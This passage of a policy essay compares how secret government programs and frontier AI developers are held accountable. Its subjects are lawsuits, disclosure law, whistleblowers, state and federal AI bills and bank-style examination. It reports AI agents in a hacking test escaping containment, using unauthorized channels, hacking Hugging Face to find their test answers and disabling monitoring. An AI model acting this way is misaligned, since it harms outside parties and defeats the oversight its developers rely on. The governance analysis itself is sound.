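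A contract also binds only those who agree to it. METR's agreement with OpenAI gives METR no right to see Microsoft's records of what OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers. When the agents left their messages on a German wiki, the site's operators were free to ignore any evaluator who asked for the logs. A federal statute gives arbitrators a limited version of an inspector general's subpoena power. They can summon outsiders to a hearing and make them bring documents, but only when a dispute is already under way, so an evaluator who merely suspects that something is wrong cannot use this power.

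The same rule also limits secrecy, because Anthropic and METR cannot bind Congress by agreeing to keep evidence confidential. A confidentiality clause is generally no defense to a congressional subpoena. A committee that wanted the evidence missing from METR's November report could demand it from either of them, and could use METR's published list of redactions to identify what to ask for.

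## What checks does a private company face that a secret agency escapes?

Congress can demand a company's confidential records, and state governments, injured businesses and shareholders can get them by suing. An agency running a secret program can often end such a suit before a judge looks at the evidence. It also has no shareholders or insurers to satisfy, and its former staff can go to prison for describing their work.

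### How an agency gets out of court

Sovereign immunity means that nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress allows it. Since 1946 Congress has let people claim money for injuries that federal employees carelessly cause, but not for injuries abroad or for decisions that involve policy judgment. Decisions about how to run an experimental program and how closely to supervise it would often count as policy. When the government loses, a permanent Treasury fund usually pays, so the agency's own budget may not suffer. People can also ask a federal judge to order an agency to stop breaking the law.

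People who sue a secret agency face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if revealing it would probably harm national security. The head of the agency has to claim the privilege, and a judge decides whether the claim is justified, sometimes without seeing the evidence.

The leading case began in 1948, when an Air Force bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia and killed nine people. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the Air Force, although no judge had read the report. One engineer's daughter obtained a copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and poor maintenance but gave no details of the secret equipment.

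When the government claims the state secrets privilege, the judge dismisses the case if it cannot continue without the secret evidence. This can protect a private company too. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, after the government stepped in and claimed the privilege. The five men suing said the company had planned the flights on which the CIA sent them to be tortured. An AI company might get the same protection for classified work it does for an agency, but not for its own training runs.

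### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. A research model that only OpenAI could use, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for what followed. By OpenAI's account, the agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared systems and reached the internet, which the test environment was supposed to prevent. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

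About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to their test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

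State governments reacted quickly. In early August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24. California served its own on September 30, and on November 16 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it.

### What California alleges

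The state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. People have traditionally used nuisance law against things like polluted water and blocked roads, so a court may find it a poor fit for AI testing.

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that during this time the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to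 single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since July.

OpenAI had already told Bonta's office, in response to the state's investigation, that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Greg Casar's group of House Democrats asked similar questions in August and received a footnote in response. But Bonta complains that OpenAI did not give his office details of all the incidents. He says the rest of its answer was public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

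Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the judge counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements instead. In 2020, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million.

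### What discovery could reveal, and when

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and send witnesses to testify under oath. If a party refuses, the judge can fine it or decide disputed points against it.

California could ask for the messages of the team that saw an agent reach the internet in May, and for records of the decision to restart testing after July 5. It could ask what the directors heard and when, and question the employees who, according to Reuters, met resistance when they wanted to investigate more widely. The company could withhold confidential legal advice, but not the facts discussed in it. A witness who knowingly lied about something important would commit perjury, which carries up to four years in prison under California law.

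Discovery could give the state much more access than invited investigators had. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR has since said that a thorough investigation would need, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and reproduce their behavior (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). California's rules let a party inspect and test an opponent's property and data, so the state could also ask to run the models. OpenAI could reasonably object to giving a hacking model to the state's experts, and the judge would have to find a safe arrangement.

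The public may see little of this at first. Judges commonly order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential, and documents that nobody files in court usually remain private. A settlement can keep them private permanently or make them public. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies in 1994, and its 1998 settlement opened more than 30 million pages of their internal documents to the public.

California sued Johnson & Johnson over the implants in May 2016. The case went to trial in 2019, and the last appeal failed in 2023. At that pace, a judge would rule on OpenAI's 2026 tests in about 2030. California courts try to finish most civil cases within two years, but complex ones often take longer. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows it is likely to win.

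If the National Security Agency had run the same test, Bonta could not have collected penalties from it, and a state court could not have enforced his subpoena. Hugging Face could have sought damages in federal court, where the government would have argued that the design of the test was a policy judgment and that the logs were state secrets. The agency would still have had to tell the intelligence committees about a significant failure, a requirement OpenAI did not face.

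### The suit against five developers

Four nonprofits went further than California on November 12, when they used the same Unfair Competition Law to ask a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the executives' warnings at length, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The groups have a harder case than Bonta does. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law, unlike the attorney general, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to. A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry based on predictions, even if the industry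 made them itself.

Courts hear whoever brings a case, and some plaintiffs will want less caution. In September, four subscribers sued several of the same companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI progress in violation of competition law (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*).

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each after its registration statement took effect on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document contained a false statement about something important to investors, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The SEC does not vouch for a filing's accuracy,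 as Anthropic had to state on the cover, so enforcement depends a good deal on such suits.

Anthropic's filing is unusually frank in places. The company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that it may become less able to measure alignment as models get better at hiding their objectives. Mowshowitz still thinks the company played the danger down to sound like a normal business.

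These warnings also protect Anthropic, because an investor can hardly complain about a risk that the company described. But a company can mislead by warning that something *might* happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over such a warning. Alphabet's managers had learned of a privacy failure at the social network Google+, and the company then repeated a general warning about privacy failures. It settled for $350 million. Anthropic would face a similar claim if it warned that models could operate outside its controls while hiding a serious case where one already had.

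Listed companies must file regular reports, which their chief executives must certify. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime, and misleading the company's financial auditor is also illegal. But these duties cover what matters to investors. An SEC rule adopted in 2023 requires prompt disclosure of important cybersecurity incidents, which it defines by the harm to the company's own systems and information, so damage by an AI agent to somebody else's website might not qualify. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

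### Insurers

An insurer has an interest in preventing accidents it would have to pay for. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. An AI insurer could likewise require a developer to have a secure test environment, or charge more to a developer without one. Federal agencies generally carry no liability insurance, so they have no insurer to inspect them.

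Insurers can also refuse coverage. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers therefore have the most influence over moderate losses, such as those from a data breach. If losses exceed a company's insurance and assets, the victims bear the rest.

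### Staff who can quit and talk

A former CIA officer who reveals classified information can face up to ten years in prison. The officer must also submit writing about intelligence work to the agency before publishing it, even if it contains nothing classified. Frank Snepp skipped this step when he published a book about the fall of Saigon. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take all his earnings from the book.

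AI researchers have much more freedom to speak publicly. Before Anthropic's listing, one of its researchers quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Neither needed a government censor's permission to speak. The State of AI noted that such statements could embarrass a company whose filing played down the same risk. Bonta also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff in his complaint.

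Confidentiality agreements limit what former employees can reveal. They can usually give a general warning safely, but describing an unreleased model's failures may lead to a lawsuit unless whistleblower law protects the disclosure. Taking trade secrets to benefit a competitor can be a crime. People also stay quiet to avoid losing money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers in 2024, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Few people would take that risk, and anyone who leaves soon knows less about the company's work than the people who stayed.

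### Do these checks come too late?

California sued four months after the attack, which it knew about because Hugging Face had caught the agents. If they had copied the test answers unnoticed, there would have been no subpoena and no count of 80 incidents. Most of the earlier escapes apparently caused nobody losses large enough to sue over. An overseer can learn a great deal about the next accident from a near miss, but a shareholder or an insurer has little to claim for one. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the company would also leave claimants with nobody to collect from.

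The objection is weaker against a state attorney general, who can seek an order about future conduct without proving a financial loss. Fear of a lawsuit also influences a company before anyone sues, since its lawyers can warn managers that a leaky test environment may be expensive. But the same lawyers may advise them to write less down and publish less. Boone reports that after OpenAI disclosed that internal agents could disable monitoring, Bonta used the disclosure against the company. If courts treat candor mainly as evidence of guilt, other developers may disclose less.

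These checks compensate most for the lack of compelled access. Discovery can reach records that no embedded evaluator has a right to see, and the company cannot classify them. Perjury and securities law also supply some of the missing penalties for lying, but only for lies to a court or an investor. The checks provide less control over money, because damages and a falling share price can make a dangerous project expensive, but a plaintiff cannot refuse to fund it the next year, as Congress can with an agency's project.

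A private company faces some independent scrutiny from judges and attorneys general, whose jobs do not depend on it. But they have no say in who sits on its safety team and do not protect those people from being fired. A fired researcher can warn the public, but the company still chooses the replacement.

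## Could legislation supply the missing powers?

A legislature can give an outsider the right to enter an AI company before anything goes wrong and make deceiving that outsider a crime. At the end of 2026, no American law did either for frontier AI developers. The laws already passed mostly require companies to report on themselves.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use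 of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

These summaries are the closest American law comes to the reports Congress receives on secret compartments, because they cover models the public cannot use. But the company writes the assessment, the state sees only a summary, and SB 53 gives the office no power to send anyone to check it.

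Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could have argued that a wiki full of agents' messages fell well short of showing such a risk.

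SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for the leading developers.

The protections for staff are stronger. If employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would make colleagues afraid to speak up.

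The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, would have had a stronger claim to protection had he taken the same information to the attorney general, but only if it revealed a danger that serious.

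New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office there that will have broad power to make and enforce rules. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it is a promising agency to oversee AI, but RAISE does not put the department's examiners inside AI companies.

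Legislators had considered more demanding bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include source code. It can also require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

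A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $14 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $420 million. The EU's whistleblower rules now also cover breaches of the act, though most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff work in the United States.

The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when secrecy matters most. The Commission's power over a model that only the developer's own staff use is therefore uncertain. The act also does not place European officials permanently in a developer's offices.

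### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill would also require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the government.

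The developer would have to give this verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems, or pay up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy. The developer could redact the public version, but the Under Secretary could read the missing passages and decide whether the law allowed the developer to remove them. METR had no such official to turn to when Anthropic made cuts to its November assessment.

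Because federal law would require the verifier's work, a deliberate lie to it could violate the false statements law.

Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. If the model involved was large enough to be covered, the escape that an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 would probably have triggered this deadline more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

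The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop training a model or using it internally if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Willful violations would carry up to ten years in prison. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of each order within three days.

This is much more than any evaluator has obtained by contract, but the bill has several weaknesses:

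- The developer chooses its verifier from the licensed organizations and can presumably favor a lenient one.
- It must answer each recommended fix within 14 days, but the bill itself does not require it to carry out the fix. The Under Secretary's regulations could.
- The fees it pays cover only the cost of registering developers, so most of the Under Secretary's budget would depend on Congress.
- The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary alone. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that every other Under Secretary of Commerce needs Senate confirmation, and suggests the difference is a leftover from an earlier draft.

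That draft, released in June as the Great American AI Act, also protected whistleblowers across the industry, but the July bill does not. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says employees could report an incident to the Under Secretary but "can't keep their job afterward". This overstates the problem for some safety staff in California, because SB 53 protects their reports to a federal authority. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports, but SB 53's ban on retaliation does not obviously fall into any of those categories.

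A separate bill would protect staff in every state. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public, catastrophic or not. A dismissed employee could complain to the Labor Department and later sue for reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights.

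The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other or related AI bills may have cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

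### A rulebook that only the companies have read

The White House chose a voluntary approach. After an executive order in June 2026, officials spent two months writing a framework for reviewing frontier models. On August 4 they presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

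Under the framework, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready to launch, so the review would miss most of what happens during training. One reported term would restrict employees' use of a model during the review, an unusual check on internal use that would last at most a month.

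Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that outsiders cannot hold companies to rules they cannot read. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes him comparing AI companies with banks, whose outside auditors know how regulators define a violation. The comparison is fair for rules, but bank regulators keep most of their findings secret.

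The table shows which of the five supports each measure would supply.

| Measure | Control of money | Compelled access | Penalties for lying | Protection from dismissal | Independent selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | No | Reports only | Civil, up to $1 million | Yes, for safety staff | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Reports only | Civil | No | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Partial: can remove a model from the market | Yes, mainly for marketed models | Fines up to 3% of revenue | Partial: EU whistleblower rules | Yes: the Commission picks the experts |
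| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Partial: emergency orders | Yes, through licensed verifiers | Civil, and probably criminal | No | Partial: the developer picks from a licensed list |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | No | No | No | Yes, for staff | No |
| White House framework (voluntary) | No | No | Probably criminal, for lies to officials | No | Yes: officials do the review |

### Do these laws cover the right models?

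On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counted operations as the statutes do, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act.

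Anthropic probably remains covered, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be covered, and "most" suggests that it has one. But many duties apply model by model. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a smaller model, include it in the summaries of internal risk, or report an incident involving it.

The whistleblower section of SB 53 is broader and covers dangers from any foundation model at a company that qualifies as a frontier developer, so an employee could have legal protection for reporting an incident that the company had no duty to report. None of these rules would apply to a developer that never qualified as a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue.

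The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as many operations to reach the same ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could then be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year, 1.1 × 10^25 the year after and 3.7 × 10^24 in the third year. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. That presumption would cover the first two successors but not the third. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

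American legislators have left officials less room to adjust. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, which is the wrong direction if efficiency is improving. The bill's drafters presumably wanted to spare small companies as large training runs became common.

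Outsiders also struggle to tell which models a law covers. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had usually been too high. A regulator with no right to inspect training records would have to rely on what the developer reported.

Computing power still has one advantage as a test: a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A law could therefore use computing power to decide which training runs need advance notice. Total spending on AI development would be a better test for deciding which companies to oversee. If a company had spent, say, $1 billion over three years, the law would cover all its models, and the company could not escape oversight by training them more efficiently.

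### How resident bank examination works

Dario Amodei compared outside evaluators at AI companies with bank supervisors, who have far more legal power. A national bank needs a federal charter to operate, and the charter subjects it to examination. A law dating from the Civil War lets federal examiners thoroughly examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months, but examiners stay at the largest banks all year. In 2012, about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) worked at JPMorgan Chase, whereas METR, an outside evaluator, has six people at Anthropic.

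A bank must provide its records to regulators, who can subpoena documents and testimony if it does not. Since 2006, a bank has also been able to share its lawyers' confidential advice with its regulator without losing the right to withhold that advice from others. A similar rule for AI companies would remove one of their better reasons for withholding their lawyers' investigation of an incident from an overseer.

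Banks fund this supervision through a fee that the OCC charges twice a year, based mainly on each bank's size. The OCC receives no appropriation from Congress. A company also pays its financial auditor but can replace one it dislikes, whereas a bank cannot stop paying the OCC because of a bad report.

Examination reports are confidential and belong to the regulator. A bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one, partly because a poor rating could frighten depositors. Examiners usually first tell the bank privately which problems to fix. If the bank does not fix them, the regulator can issue a public order to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines that can exceed $2 million a day in the worst cases, and ban an executive from banking. Obstructing the examination is also a crime.

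A bank examiner can lead the regulator to force changes but can tell the public almost nothing. An embedded evaluator can publish conclusions but has no way to force changes. To limit conflicts of interest, the law also makes a bank's senior examiner wait a year after leaving the government before working for that bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2023 examiners with all these powers failed to save Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had tripled in size in about two years and invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. After the bank announced losses, customers withdrew about $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed it the next day.

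The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, found that supervisors had seen many of the problems. In late 2021 they identified serious weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals, but they rated its management satisfactory until the following summer. They noted faults in how it handled interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. In August 2022 they began preparing an agreement that would require the bank to fix its problems, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

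By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Barr blamed weaker rules and a culture in which supervisors felt they needed more evidence and more agreement before acting.

This is evidence against the view that overseers mainly need access. The examiners had better access than METR is likely to get and could have acted on what they found. AI overseers may also have less time to hesitate than bank examiners do, as the speed of the attack on Hugging Face suggests. They would need automatic deadlines, so that an examiner has to justify waiting as well as acting.

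It does not show that bank examination is useless, because examiners have no doubt persuaded many banks to fix problems before they became serious, and most of those successes remain confidential.

### A statute with all five powers

Congress could combine parts of these models in a single law covering every company above a spending threshold. One provision could supply each support:

- For control of money, a developer would give a federal agency 30 days' notice of any training run above a set cost and of any new model for internal use. The agency could suspend either for 60 days by publishing its reasons, and cloud suppliers would have to stop providing computing power for a suspended run. Developers would fund the agency through compulsory fees.
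- For compelled access, resident examiners could read any record, interview any employee and test any model. They could subpoena suppliers and other outsiders, and the developer would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours.
- To punish lying, deliberately misleading an examiner or a licensed evaluator would carry up to five years in prison. A named executive would sign a quarterly attestation about incidents and safeguards after asking every relevant team.
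- To protect people from dismissal, employees could speak freely to examiners and licensed evaluators. A company would have to send the agency its specific reasons 30 days before dismissing a member of its safety staff, though it could suspend the person's access immediately.
- For independent selection, the agency would assign outside evaluators and rotate them every few years. The president would nominate its head, and the Senate would have to confirm the choice.

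An unfixed finding would go to the agency's head after 30 days and become a binding order after 60, unless the head explained to Congress in writing why it should not. Under that rule, Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings could not have stayed open for long without someone senior taking responsibility.

The power to suspend a training run would meet the most resistance. A mistaken suspension could cost a developer a lot of money and let a less careful rival catch up. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by allowing suspension only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, but examiners will rarely be sure that it is. A short suspension for a serious, unfixed safety problem, quickly reviewed by a judge, seems a reasonable compromise.

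### Would the courts allow it?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal safety inspector needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business whose owner had turned him away. Some industries are an exception because the government has long regulated them closely. In 2015 the Court said it had recognized only four such industries, including mining and firearms dealing, and refused to add hotels.

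Frontier AI is too new for Congress to count on that exception. Congress could instead have a judge approve an examination plan for each developer every year. The judge would not need evidence of a crime, because the 1978 decision allows warrants based on a neutral inspection plan. The developer could challenge an unusual demand before it had to comply. This would take some of a resident examiner's time, but far less than a lawsuit would.

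Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government could require the data as a condition of selling a pesticide, but that revealing it after promising secrecy could be a taking. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to publication of tobacco companies' ingredient lists.

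So an examiner who reads a developer's secrets raises less of a constitutional problem than one who publishes them. The statute could let the agency share the full evidence with Congress in confidence and publish its conclusions, with enough explanation to show how it reached them.

Protecting the examiners' jobs has become harder since *Trump v. Slaughter*. An agency that suspends training runs and imposes fines uses executive power, so the president could probably dismiss its head at will. Congress could leave enforcement to the agency and have an office inside Congress, like GAO, examine developers under a director with a long fixed term. In 1976 the Supreme Court indicated that people appointed by Congress may investigate and gather information but may not enforce the law. It confirmed that limit ten years later, when it ruled that the Comptroller General could not order spending cuts.

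Commerce or another executive department would then decide whether to issue orders. A president could still block enforcement but could not dismiss the people who wrote the report. The arrangement would be awkward because the office that inspected the companies could not give them orders, and a court might object to a congressional office inspecting private companies all year. Still, a president would find the office harder to silence than an ordinary agency.

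### State laws in the meantime

Opponents of state AI laws want a single national standard. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The center is right that an executive order alone cannot override state law. Congress can, and an agency can do so only with authority from Congress.

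The FRONTIER Act would override much of this state law. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary names the California and New York laws and a third from Illinois. Developers reasonably complain about filing similar reports with several states, but a weak federal law that blocks stronger state ones could leave less oversight than before. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal proposal yet but judged it harmful overall because of its broad preemption. Congress could avoid much of this problem by overriding a state duty only once an equivalent federal one was working.

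### Who would do the examining?

Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and developers pay them very well. King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favors licensed private verifiers because they can update their methods without a new law. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs.

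An AI agency would need a manageable number of examiners. Forty at each of five developers would make 200, while the OCC employs more than 3,000 people. Bank regulators already set their own pay outside the normal civil service scale, and fees would let an AI agency do the same. The agency still could not match the shares that a frontier developer offers. It would probably have to rely on people who want the work for a few years, so rules about their next job would matter more.

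The Institute for Security and Technology also warns about the deadline in a proposal for mandatory government testing. A developer could release its model if the testers did not finish in time, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models it had not finished testing.

Examiners who stay at a company can grow too close to it. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had often deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their superiors. Fees can also give regulators a reason to be lenient if companies can choose who regulates them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress later abolished that office. If a single agency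 oversaw AI, companies could not switch to a more lenient one. Rotating examiners would make friendships less of a problem, though each new team would need months to learn how the company worked.

### Why not leave it to the security agencies?

The June 2026 order relies on the NSA and other security bodies instead of creating a regulator, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes. This makes sense for testing whether a model can break into a power grid, because the NSA already has cleared staff, secure computers and experience with cyberattacks. A civilian agency would take years to build the same expertise.

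But if a security agency ran all AI oversight, the oversight would become a government secret. The public would depend on the congressional intelligence committees to check it, and those committees have had trouble getting documents from the agencies. Classification could also weaken outside checks on the companies, because a court might then dismiss an injured business's lawsuit under the state secrets privilege.

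The agencies also want to use these models. An agency that hopes to use a model for hacking has a reason to tolerate the abilities an overseer should worry about. The Pentagon spent early 2026 pressing Anthropic for fewer restrictions. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory AI testing at the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs civilian laboratories but also builds nuclear weapons, so it has experience protecting secrets and keeps many of its own. Wherever Congress puts the examiners, it could let them borrow NSA specialists for particular tests but require the examiners to publish their rules and the number of models they examine. It could also put classified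 details in an annex, as it does with the intelligence budget, so that one dangerous finding would not make the whole report secret.
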